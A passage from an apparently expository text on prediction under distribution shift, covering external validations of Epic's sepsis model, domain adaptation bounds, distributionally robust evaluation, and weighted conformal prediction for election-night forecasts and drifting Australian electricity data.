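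Later work supports this account. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* summarizes a study by Kamran and colleagues of 77,582 patients, in which the model's AUC was 0.62 for scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. HealthITAnalytics reports an accuracy of about 53%, little better than chance, for scores from before clinicians ordered a blood culture. The researchers thought some of the model's inputs might reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

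*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 encounters from 2023 at two emergency departments in Houston. Within a six-hour window, the model had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a precision of 7.6%. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

### Alert volume when COVID-19 arrived

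In April 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 case in each of four health systems. The daily share of patients who generated an alert rose from 9% (953 of 10,159) three weeks before the first case to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35%, while the number of alerts rose by 43%.

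The proportion may have been higher because hospitals had canceled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. The team did not measure the alerts' accuracy. Even correct alerts might have been of limited use, because hospitals designed their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections.

### Splitting a change in risk into two parts

The alert counts show that the inputs changed, but not whether patients with the same inputs had the same chance of sepsis as before. A change in the model's error rate can be split into a part due to the change in inputs and a part due to any change in the chance of sepsis among patients with the same inputs.

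Let s(x) and t(x) be the probabilities of input x in the source and the target. Let r_S(x) and r_T(x) be the model's average loss on patients with that input in each place. The two risks are then

R_S = the sum over x of s(x) r_S(x)

R_T = the sum over x of t(x) r_T(x)

Now take the sum of t(x) r_S(x), which is the risk if the target's patients had the source's outcomes. Adding it to the difference and subtracting it again changes nothing, and regrouping the terms gives

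R_T − R_S = Σ [t(x) − s(x)] r_S(x) + Σ t(x) [r_T(x) − r_S(x)]

The first sum is the effect of changed inputs and is zero under pure concept shift. The second is the effect of a changed outcome rule and is zero under pure covariate shift. A hospital can estimate the first sum from the developer's labeled data and its own unlabeled records, but it needs its own labels to estimate the second.

For example, suppose the input is only whether the model alerts, and the error rates are Michigan's, where 87.9% of alerts and 5.4% of non-alerts were wrong. If the share of cases with an alert rises from 9.4% to 20.5%, as it did in the 24 hospitals, the first sum is 0.112 × (0.879 − 0.054), or 9.2 percentage points. If precision also falls from 12% to 8% because the virus produces the same vital signs as sepsis, the second sum is 0.205 × 0.041, or 0.8 points. The total error rate then rises from 13.2%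 to 23.2%.

The split depends on the convention for the middle term. If that term combined the source's patients with the target's outcomes, the two parts would be 9.7 and 0.4 points, with the same total. The split also depends on which inputs it uses. If the patients who set off alerts in April 2020 differed from those who did so in January, a split by alert alone puts the effect in the second part, while a split by the full medical record might put it in the first. The first sum is undefined for some patients, because r_S(x) has no value for an input that never occurred in the source, as with COVID-19, which no patient in Epic's development data had.

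### Precision where sepsis is rarer

Now suppose that the only change is a label shift, in which sepsis becomes rarer but looks the same. Sensitivity and specificity then stay the same, but precision does not. If π is the share of patients with sepsis, Bayes' rule gives

precision = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

At Michigan, the prevalence of sepsis, π, was 6.6%, so the precision is 0.33 × 0.066 divided by (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934), or 12%. In a hospital where sepsis is half as common, π is 3.3% and the precision falls to 6.2% with the same error rates. Staff there would evaluate 16 flagged patients to find one case, compared with eight at Michigan.

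An alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by 0.33/0.17, or about 1.9, wherever the model runs, so odds that were low before the alert stay low after it. The overall error rate improves from 20.4% to 18.7% because there are fewer cases to miss, but the alerts become half as reliable. A hospital that monitored only the error rate would not detect this loss of reliability.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each tuned the model locally. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same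 patients. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were a fair guide. According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

The researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. These thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a score of 30 was above the threshold at some hospitals and below it at others. The last column below shows what precision would have been, by Bayes' rule, if specificity had been 83% at every site, as it was at Michigan.

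| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Specificity | Precision | Predicted precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 19% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 11% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 6% |

MetroHealth's alerts were more reliable than Michigan's, although label shift alone would have made them the least reliable of the four. Specificity rose where sepsis was rarer. The two sites with the weaker results were referral centers with more complicated patients, and more of their cases began after admission, when sepsis is harder to recognize. An earlier study of the model's first version, covering nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters, found the same pattern. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital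 factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

The results also exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the new version gives unreliable scores in that hour if the count is missing. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

The model's measured performance depends on whether each patient or each hourly score counts as one case. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. Taking each patient's highest score gave an AUC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5%. Judging each hourly score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUC of 0.62 and a precision of about 4%, or 24 false alerts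 for each true one. The hourly results are closer to what clinicians experience. Scoring by patient favors the model because patients without sepsis go home sooner and have less time to set off a false alarm.

### A bound for a hospital without labels

A hospital considering the model has thousands of its own records but no reliable sepsis labels until experts review the charts. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound on the target error that uses the unlabeled records. In the form given by *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020), it is

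R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

for any rule h in a class H of yes-or-no rules. The divergence d(S, T) comes from pairs of rules in H. For each pair, take the probability that the two rules disagree about a patient, and compare this probability in the source and the target. Half of d is the largest difference that any pair produces. It involves no true outcomes, so a hospital can estimate it without labels, in practice by training a classifier to tell source records from target records.

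The last term involves h*, the rule in H with the smallest sum of source and target errors. That sum is λ.

The proof starts from a patient in the target whom h gets wrong. Either h* also gets that patient wrong or h and h* disagree, so R_T(h) is at most R_T(h*) plus the probability that they disagree in the target. That probability is at most the probability that they disagree in the source plus ½ d. In the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which has probability at most R_S(h) + R_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, with λ = R_S(h*) + R_T(h*).

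The COVID-19 figures give a lower bound on the divergence d. The sepsis model disagrees with a rule that never alerts exactly when the model alerts. The alerting share rose by 11 percentage points, so ½ d was at least 0.11. Any hospital could have calculated this bound from its alert log.

The bound has to include λ, even though nobody can measure it without target labels. Suppose a model errs on 5% of source patients, and a new hospital's unlabeled records look exactly like the source's. The model still errs on 5% if the same patients have sepsis as would have had it in the source, but on 95% if every outcome is reversed. The unlabeled records are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can tell the two apart, and a bound that holds in both has to allow for 95%.

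Hospitals use different definitions of sepsis, and a model's measured accuracy can change with the definition. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham and judged the same scores by three official definitions. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the consensus definition that researchers use, with 5,832 cases. It was 0.94 under the federal definition for reporting hospital quality, with 2,366 cases, and 0.85 under the definition that public health agencies use for surveillance.

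Here the first definition is the source and the second is the target. The patients are the same, so the divergence is zero. At least 3,466 encounters have different labels under the two definitions, and any rule gets each of these wrong under one definition or the other, so λ is at least 1.7%. That is large compared with the 2.9% of patients who have sepsis under the first definition.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes that adaptation can fail even when the divergence is zero. Some methods try to lower the bound by training a network to represent source and target data similarly. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that this also changes λ. *Joint Contrastive Learning* cites an experiment in which λ was much higher on features trained this way than on those of an ordinary image network. Aligning the data can discard the details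 that distinguished one outcome from the other.

Some versions of the bound omit λ. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) replaces it with the error that the true rule of one place makes in the other. This error has a clearer meaning than λ, but estimating it also requires labels from both places.

A hospital that relies on the bound therefore has to assume that λ is small. It can support this assumption by checking that it defines sepsis as the developer did, orders tests at similar points in a patient's care and records them in the same way. More unlabeled records would not establish these facts about medical practice.

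### The worst case over a set of distributions

Another approach, distributionally robust evaluation, leaves the target unspecified and considers how large the error could be in any target that isn't too far from the source. It uses an ambiguity set, which is a set of distributions, any of which might be the true one. The worst-case risk is the largest risk over this set. The set usually contains every distribution within some distance of the source, and that distance is called the radius.

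The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of the distance between two distributions. For a target distribution T and a source distribution S, it is the average of ln(T(z)/S(z)) over cases drawn from T, where z is a case with its outcome. It is zero when the distributions are identical.

For a loss of 0 or 1, the worst case has a simple form. Let p be the source error and q the target error. Grouping all cases into right and wrong answers can only lower the divergence, so

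KL(T, S) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The two sides are equal when the target raises the probability of every mistake by the same factor, so the worst-case error is the largest q for which the right-hand side is within the radius. For p = 5% and a radius of 0.05, this is q = 13.2%. The first term is then 0.132 × ln 2.64 = 0.128 and the second is 0.868 × ln 0.914 = −0.078, which add up to 0.05. In the worst case, the error rises from 5% to about 13% and every mistake becomes 2.6 times as likely.

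For any other bounded loss ℓ and a radius ρ, the worst-case risk is the minimum, over positive numbers τ, of

τρ + τ ln( average over S of e^(ℓ/τ) )

so developers can compute it from the source data alone.

The KL divergence is infinite if the target contains cases that are impossible in the source. A KL ambiguity set can therefore include distributions in which rare patients become common, but none that contain a new disease. The Wasserstein distance allows for new cases. It is the smallest average distance that cases would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, given a measure of distance between two cases.

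Suppose that an alarm goes off at 38.5 °C and is wrong for 5% of patients. Suppose also that another 8% of patients, the correctly classified ones closest to the threshold, are 0.25 °C from it on average. Moving them just across the threshold without changing their true outcomes would make the alarm wrong for them too, and would shift temperatures by an average of 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02 °C per patient. A Wasserstein radius of 0.02 °C therefore allows an error rate of 13%. A thermometer that reads 0.25 °C too high would shift the distribution by more than ten times that distance.

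### How large the radius should be

A worst case can be calculated for any radius, so a guarantee is only as good as the reason for choosing its radius. Sampling error justifies only a small one. With 1,000 test cases and 95% confidence, a KL radius of about 0.0014 is enough, which turns a 5% error rate into a worst case of 6.2%, close to the exact bound for the roadside camera. Any larger radius has to be justified by a change in the world.

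One way to account for the shift to a new hospital is to measure earlier shifts. Suppose researchers have labeled data from nine hospitals and calculate how far each hospital's data is from the developer's. If a tenth hospital is exchangeable with these nine, the rank argument behind conformal prediction applies, and the chance that its data is further from the developer's than that of all nine is at most one in ten. This method requires labels from nine hospitals and accurate estimates of the distances, and a pandemic would break the exchangeability.

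Developers can also work backwards and report the radius at which the error becomes unacceptable. For example, a 5% error rate can double at a KL radius of 0.021. Hospital staff can compare that radius with changes they have seen. In the first weeks of COVID-19, in spring 2020, the share of patients with alerts rose from 9.4% to 20.5%. By the same inequality, the KL divergence between the two patient populations was at least 0.057. A guarantee with a radius of 0.05 would therefore no longer have applied, even if no diagnosis had been wrong.

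Critics object that worst-case bounds are too pessimistic. The worst case is a population concentrated on exactly the cases the model gets wrong, and there is no reason to expect a change in a hospital's patients to produce one. A hospital that relied on the 13% bound might reject a useful tool that would have erred on 6% of its patients.

The lowest AUC for the sepsis model in Epic's documents is 0.76, which means that the model ranks 24% of pairs of patients, one with sepsis and one without, in the wrong order. At Michigan it ranked 37% of pairs in the wrong order. Applied to pairs, the inequality shows that a KL radius below 0.04 around Epic's data would not have included the Michigan result. This is some evidence that the radius in the worked example is not unreasonably large.

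Developers can also make the ambiguity set smaller by allowing only changes they consider plausible. For the roadside camera, they might allow the shares of daylight, dusk and night pictures to change but assume that the error rate in each kind of light stays the same. Within the same radius of 0.05, the worst-case error is then 6.9% instead of 13.2%. This bound is much more useful, but it holds only if nothing else changes and the radius is large enough. The new valley, where 30% of the pictures were taken at night, was at a divergence of 0.16, well outside that radius.

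### Which kind of shift mattered most

Restricting the set to changed inputs makes sense only if the outcome rule is stable, and the sepsis studies suggest that it often isn't. At Mass General Brigham, changing the definition of sepsis moved the AUC between 0.85 and 0.94 for the same patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues found a spread only slightly wider, from 0.82 to 0.92, when they compared four health systems under a single definition. Singh also attributes the original Michigan result mainly to how Epic had defined and timed sepsis.

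Changes in the patients matter too, as the COVID-19 alerts and the nine-hospital study show, but few studies separate the two effects. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and gave seven more false alarms than it had in its own period. Those figures combine the effects of changes in patients, treatment and record-keeping over nearly a decade. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in the revised model over almost six months, while its version, settings and definitions of sepsis stayed fixed.

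## Election-night forecasts: correcting for data that arrive in a biased order

Election forecasters know which counties have reported, which have not, and who lives in each. When they predict the remaining votes, they can therefore correct a prediction interval for a change in the inputs, as long as nothing else has changed. A hospital that installs a sepsis model seldom has such information about how its patients differ from the developer's.

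### The Washington Post's model

In 2020 the Washington Post ran a live model that estimated how many votes remained uncounted and which candidate they favored. Jeremy Bowers, the Post's director of engineering, said it was not meant to call races, according to Axios' *The Washington Post won't predict the election outcome* (2020). The Post's *2020-election-night-model* (2020) combines conformal prediction with quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile of the outcome instead of its average. For example, about 5% of similar counties should fall below a fitted 5th percentile.

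An earlier version had run into the problem of reporting order. *Predicting Elections using Live Data at The Washington Post* (Bronner, Johri and Bowers, 2020) describes a trial on Virginia's 2019 state elections that predicted turnout in about 2,000 precincts. The model assumed that turnout was normally distributed, and its prediction intervals were meant to cover 95% of results. With three-quarters of precincts reporting, they covered 86% for the House of Delegates and 81% for the state Senate. Rural precincts had reported first, and turnout was probably high in the urban precincts that reported later. Bronner and colleagues also suspected that the intervals shrank too quickly during the night, so reporting order may not explain the whole shortfall.

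### Where exchangeability fails

Split conformal prediction would use the reported counties as the calibration set. The rank argument requires an uncounted county's error to be equally likely to take any rank among the reported counties' errors. This would hold if counties reported in random order, but polls close earlier in the East, and the first counts usually come from small communities with more in-person voting, as Stanford News' *Stanford statisticians and Washington Post data scientists build more honest prediction models* (2021) explains. If the model makes larger errors in big or western counties, an uncounted county's error tends to rank near the top, and the intervals miss the true result too often.

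A biased reporting order does no harm if errors have the same distribution in every kind of county. If the distributions differ, the remedy depends on why some counties report late. When lateness depends only on features that forecasters record, such as size and income, reported and uncounted counties with the same features have the same distribution of results, and the problem is a covariate shift. But a county may also report late because unexpectedly many people voted there. Late counties then have more votes than early ones with the same features, and no correction based on those features can remove the difference.

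The Post's team dealt with the biased order by assuming that once a county finished counting, its change since 2016 was a guide to the change in similar counties. The team tested this on every presidential election from 1992 and found that the predictions closely matched the results. In 2020 the model predicted for several days that Joe Biden would win Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, and he did. Three correct winners are weak evidence about the intervals, because those states tend to swing together.

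### Weighting errors by the likelihood ratio

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to restore the coverage guarantee when only the inputs change. Their method gives more weight to calibration errors from the kinds of case that are more common in the target. With s(x) and t(x) again the probabilities of input x in the source and the target, the likelihood ratio is

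w(x) = t(x) / s(x)

If a kind of county makes up 10% of the reported counties and 30% of the uncounted ones, its ratio is 3. For a new case with input x, each calibration case gets the weight

pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / ( w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x) )

The new case gets the remaining weight, w(x) divided by the same total. Its error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The weighted quantile q is the smallest error for which the weights of all errors no larger than it add up to at least 1 − α. The interval is the forecast plus or minus q, and it contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α. With equal weights, q is the k-th smallest error, as in ordinary split conformal prediction.

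These weights are right because each is proportional to the chance that its case is the new one, given the n + 1 cases as an unordered set. If case i is the new one, the probability of the data has a factor of t(xᵢ) for that case and s(xⱼ) for each of the others. Dividing by the product of s over all the cases, which does not depend on i, turns these factors into w(xᵢ). The probabilities of the outcomes given the inputs do not depend on i either, because the outcome rule is the same in source and target. The new error therefore exceeds the weighted quantile with probability at most α.

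Suppose three rural and two suburban counties have reported, and the uncounted counties are 20% rural and 80% suburban. Dividing each type's share of uncounted counties by its share of reported ones gives 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 for rural counties and 0.8/0.4 = 2 for suburban ones. If the next county to forecast is suburban, the ratios for all six counties add up to 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2 = 7.

| Error (points) | County | Ratio | Weight | Running total |
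|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rural | 1/3 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 2 | Rural | 1/3 | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 | Suburban | 2 | 28.6% | 38.1% |
| 4 | Rural | 1/3 | 4.8% | 42.9% |
| 8 | Suburban | 2 | 28.6% | 71.4% |
| Infinite | New county | 2 | 28.6% | 100% |

For a 60% target, ordinary conformal prediction takes the fourth smallest error, so the margin is 4 points. The weighted running total passes 60% only at the fifth error, so the weighted margin is 8 points. For a 75% target, the ordinary margin is 8 points and the weighted margin is infinite.

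Weighting in effect shrinks the calibration set, because a few heavy cases determine the result. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(sum of the ratios)² / (sum of their squares)

In the example this is 5² / 8.33, so five errors are worth three.

### What the method assumes, and the cost of estimating the ratio

The guarantee requires independent cases and three other conditions. First, the outcome must depend on the inputs in the same way in reported and uncounted counties. Second, the inputs must overlap, meaning that every kind of uncounted county must also be able to appear among the reported ones. If no large city can report before midnight, the ratio for large cities is infinite and there are no errors from them to weight. Third, forecasters must know the ratio, at least up to a constant factor, which cancels out of the weights.

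In most applications nobody knows the ratio, but developers can estimate it without any outcomes by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier gives an input the probability p of coming from the target, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p), up to a constant factor.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test cases to create a covariate shift and repeated the experiment on 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary split conformal prediction, set for 90% coverage, covered 82.2% of the shifted cases. Weighting by the true ratio raised this to 90.8%. Weighting by an estimated ratio gave 91.0%, whether the classifier was a logistic regression or a random forest (an average of many decision trees), but the random forest sometimes produced much longer intervals. In about 2% of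 cases it assigned a probability of 1 that an input came from the target distribution, which made the ratio infinite, so the researchers capped its probabilities at 0.99.

This test was favorable because it had only five inputs and the artificial shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Comparing two populations on hundreds of features is much harder.

The total variation distance gives a limit on the damage from a wrong ratio. An estimated ratio ŵ, scaled to average 1 over the source, is the exact ratio for some other target population. The method guarantees coverage there, and coverage in the true target can be lower by at most the distance between the two populations, which is

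½ × average over S of |ŵ − w|

This holds if forecasters estimate the ratio from data other than the calibration errors. In the example, if 90% of the uncounted counties are really suburban, not 80%, the distance is 0.1 and a 60% interval is guaranteed only 50% coverage.

Even with the true ratio, the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, and an election night provides just one. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that coverage varies more between calibration sets after weighting, because the effective sample is smaller. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) bounds coverage for the specific calibration set used, but still assumes the ratio is known.

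Some bounds of this kind depend on the largest ratio and can be far too cautious. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where the ratio is about 21 for one group and 0.99 for everyone else. A bound scaled by the largest ratio treats the calibration set as about 21 times smaller than it is. But the group makes up about 0.05% of the source, so by the rule of thumb the effective sample size falls by only a sixth. To correct for this, the paper raises the target level by an explicit amount and caps very large ratios.

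### The 2020 counties as a test

Barber and colleagues tested a different kind of weighting on the 2020 presidential election. They used each county's ethnic makeup, ages, sex ratio, income and education to predict the percentage change in its Democratic vote since 2016. To imitate a biased reporting order, they trained on the 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and tested on the other 1,957. They used full conformal prediction, which refits the model for each candidate outcome instead of setting calibration data aside.

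For each test county, they weighted every Eastern county by its demographic similarity in 2016. The weight was e^(−γd), where d is the distance between the two counties' features and γ controls how quickly the weight falls as d grows. They chose γ to give an effective sample size of about 100. The table shows the coverage for a 90% target.

| Method | Least squares | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|
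| Ordinary conformal prediction | 74.3% | 78.2% |
| Weighted errors | 82.0% | 83.6% |
| Weighted errors and weighted model fitting | 84.0% | 83.5% |

These similarity weights depend on which county is being forecast, so they are not likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio compares two populations, and its value for a reported county is the same whichever county comes next. In the worked example, likelihood ratios count suburban errors six times as much as rural ones even when the next county is rural, because the uncounted counties are mostly suburban. Similarity weights would favor the rural errors for that county.

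The two kinds of weight also have different guarantees. Likelihood-ratio weights give the stated coverage if the three conditions hold. If the ratio is wrong, coverage can fall short by up to the distance between the assumed and true target populations, even when the data are exchangeable. The weights in the county experiment come from 2016 data, so Barber and colleagues could treat them as fixed before any 2020 votes were cast. Fixed weights can be chosen without knowing the shift, and they give the stated coverage if the data are exchangeable. If the data are not exchangeable, coverage can fall short by up to a weighted sum of total variation distances, which nobody can calculate on election night.

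Coverage fell six to eight points short of the target because the eastern counties differed from the rest in ways that the weights didn't capture. Barber and colleagues had assumed that counties with similar demographics in 2016 would produce nearly exchangeable results in 2020. But two counties with the same ages and incomes can swing differently if one is in Georgia and the other in Arizona, because campaigns and local issues differ between the states. Weights only change how much each eastern county counts, so they add no information about what is particular to western ones. Chance is a less likely explanation, since 100 independent calibration cases would make coverage vary by only about three points. This was one election with one artificial split, so the gaps may be larger or smaller on other nights.

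### Later election nights

The Washington Post kept developing its model and released the code as a package in 2022. The Post can also use the package to rerun a past election with only the places that have reported so far. The error in that rerun indicates how representative those places are. The check depends on the two elections having similar voting patterns.

By 2024 the model's developers considered the earlier version unstable. *Election modeling in 2024*, by Cherian, Bronner and Candès, describes a replacement for the early part of the night, when only about 250 counties may have finished counting. The new version combines a forecast from each county's demographics and past votes with an extrapolation from its partial count. The extrapolation is needed because counties don't count ballots in random order either. In 2020 the votes counted after election night leaned Democratic, a pattern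 known as the blue shift. *Blue Shift in 2020 Election* (2021) examines this pattern. State rules on mail ballots affect the direction and size of such shifts, so the model estimates the correction within each state.

The new version also calibrates its intervals within groups of counties that have historically had different amounts of error. If coverage is 90% among rural counties and 90% among suburban ones, it is 90% for any mixture of the two, so forecasters don't need the likelihood ratio between groups. This protects against a change in the mix of groups, but not against differences between early and late counties within a group. The calibration also needs enough finished counties in each group, and few counties have finished early in the night.

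Other newsrooms also model the missing votes. In 2020 the CBS decision desk estimated the partisan lean of areas with outstanding absentee ballots, one of its members told the Harvard Gazette (2024). The Associated Press estimates turnout in each race because there is usually no official count of outstanding ballots, according to OPB's *The AP has called winners in elections for more than 170 years* (2024). Decision Desk HQ doesn't run its live model in many safe states because too little data arrives from them.

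The November 2026 midterms showed that an early sample can mislead. Shutt and Figueroa reported in *Democrats poised to take US House majority in midterm blowout* that by 11 p.m. Eastern time, the Associated Press had called 142 House districts for Democrats and 85 for Republicans. If the remaining districts had split in the same proportion, Democrats would have won about 272 of the 435 seats. The Cook Political Report, which rates races, expected them to win between 230 and 240. Calls come earlier in lopsided districts and in states that count quickly, so the called seats were not a random sample.

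More than 61 million people voted early in 2026, compared with a record of nearly 46 million in the 2022 midterms. When many ballots arrive by mail, a forecast depends more on the order in which each county counts its own votes. Reweighting the finished counties does not correct a county's partial count, so forecasters need separate evidence about the ballots not yet counted.

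## Electricity data in Australia: prediction intervals under gradual drift

Unlike election forecasters, electricity forecasters can't list the cases they have yet to predict, because those cases haven't happened yet. Often they can assume only that conditions change gradually, so that the next half hour's data will be more like last week's than last year's.

The ELEC2 dataset is a common test of prediction methods under gradual drift. Michael Harries described it in a 1999 report at the University of New South Wales. It gives electricity price and demand in the Australian states of New South Wales and Victoria, and the amount transferred between them, every half hour. The record runs from May 7, 1996 to December 5, 1998, according to *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026).

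Barber and colleagues used the two prices and the two demands to predict the transfer. They kept only the half hours between 9 a.m. and noon, to remove the daily cycle, and dropped an initial period in which the recorded transfer never changed. This left 3,444 time points, or six a day for 574 days. *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) also drops the constant period but keeps every half hour, leaving 27,552 points.

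### Weights that decay with age

At each time point after the first 100, Barber and colleagues fitted a least-squares model to the earlier data and computed a 90% interval for the next transfer. Ordinary conformal prediction weights all past errors equally, but their version gives an error k steps old the weight r^k, with r = 0.99, so the weight halves every 69 points, or about every eleven or twelve mornings. The new case has weight 1, and the margin is a weighted quantile, as in the election-night method. The weights depend only on age, so forecasters can fix them in advance, without a likelihood ratio.

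### The bound on the coverage gap

Let Z be the sequence of n past points followed by the new one, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with point i and the new point swapped. Let R(Z) be the list of the model's errors on all n + 1 points. If pᵢ is the share of the weight on point i and d is the total variation distance, then

coverage gap ≤ the sum over past points of pᵢ × d( R(Z), R(Zⁱ) )

The theorem assumes nothing about how the data arise. If they are exchangeable, every distance is zero and there is no gap.

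In the proof, a point is strange if its error exceeds the weighted 90% quantile of all n + 1 errors. By the definition of a quantile, the strange points together hold at most 10% of the weight. The next step is to choose a random position K, with probability equal to its share of the weight, and swap the point there with the new one.

Whenever the interval misses, the new point's error is larger than the interval's margin. The margin is at least as large as the weighted quantile of the swapped list, because it counts the new error as infinite. The new error therefore exceeds that quantile too, which makes the new point strange in its new position. This comparison works only if no past point has more weight than the new one, which is why the weights can't be larger than 1.

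The probability of a miss is therefore at most the sum over i of pᵢ times the probability that point i is strange in Zⁱ. In the original sequence Z, the same sum is the expected total weight of the strange points, which is at most 10%. Swapping changes the probability that point i is strange by at most d(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)), because total variation distance limits the change in the probability of any event. Adding these changes, each weighted by pᵢ, to the 10% gives the bound.

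The proof uses only the list of errors, so the distances between errors can replace the distances between whole data points, which can make the bound much smaller. If demand grows every year while its relationship to the transfer stays the same, old data points are easy to tell from new ones, but their errors look alike. Barber and colleagues work out such a case for least squares, with time-series inputs and independent noise of constant size. The distance between the error lists shrinks towards zero as the number of data points grows, even when the distance between the data sequences does not.

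Even the total variation distance between error distributions can count changes that don't affect an interval's coverage, because a miss depends only on whether an error exceeds a threshold. For independent data, *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) bounds the loss of coverage with variants of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of falling below any one threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance never exceeds the total variation distance and can be far smaller. If errors were always even numbers of megawatts one year and odd numbers the next, the total variation distance would be 1, but the chance of exceeding any given threshold might barely change.

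### Gradual drift

If the points are independent, swapping two of them changes the distribution by at most twice the distance between the two. Suppose the distribution moves by at most ε per step, so that a point k steps old is at most εk away from the new one. The coverage gap is then at most 2ε times the weighted average age of the data. With a long history and weights r^k, the average age is (1 − r) × (r + 2r² + 3r³ + …), which equals r/(1 − r), so

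coverage gap ≤ 2εr / (1 − r)

With r = 0.99, the average age is 99 steps. If ε is 0.0001, the gap is at most 2 percentage points, so a 90% interval has at least 88% coverage. If ε is 0.0005, the gap can be up to 10 points. Equal weights on all 3,443 earlier points would give an average age of about 1,700 steps, and the gap could then be up to 34 points even with ε at 0.0001.

An abrupt change is harder to handle. If the distribution changed completely k steps ago and has been stable since, the bound is about r^k. With r = 0.99, it is 37 points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300 steps (50 mornings of data).

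### The best window length

A smaller r makes the bound tighter but leaves fewer errors to calibrate on. The table shows both effects for a long history. The effective sample size is (1 + r)/(1 − r), using the same rule of thumb as for the counties.

| r | Average age (steps) | Largest gap if ε = 0.0005 | Effective sample size | Weight of the new case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 999 | 99.9 points | 1,999 | 0.1% |
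| 0.99 | 99 | 9.9 points | 199 | 1% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 1.9 points | 39 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 points | 19 | 10% |

The last row is useless for a 90% target. With any finite history, the new case has slightly more than 10% of the weight, so the weights on past errors add up to less than 90% and the interval is infinitely wide. The coverage gap is zero only because the interval contains every possible value.

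The calculation of the best compromise is simplest for a window that counts the last m errors equally and ignores the rest. Coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about √(0.1 × 0.9/m), or 0.3/√m. The average age is about m/2, so drift costs at most εm. The total is

0.3/√m + εm

Setting its derivative to zero gives m = (0.15/ε)^(2/3). For ε = 0.0001, the best window has 131 errors and the total is 3.9 points. For ε = 0.0005, it has 45 errors and the total is 6.7 points. The smallest total is proportional to the cube root of ε, so halving it would require drift eight times slower. At the best window, the sampling error is always twice the drift error.

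This sum adds a typical fluctuation to a worst-case loss, so it helps to choose a window but isn't a guarantee. It also suggests that r = 0.99 is a good choice when ε is about 0.00005. The best window would then be about 199 errors, which has about the same average age and effective sample size as the weights with r = 0.99.

### The older theory of learning under drift

Computer scientists studied this trade-off for training models long before anyone applied it to prediction intervals. *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994) studies the case where the inputs keep the same distribution while the correct labels slowly change. The learner uses whichever rule disagrees least with the most recent examples and ignores the older ones. Up to a logarithmic factor, it can tolerate drift per step proportional to the square of the allowed error rate, divided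 by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class of rules.

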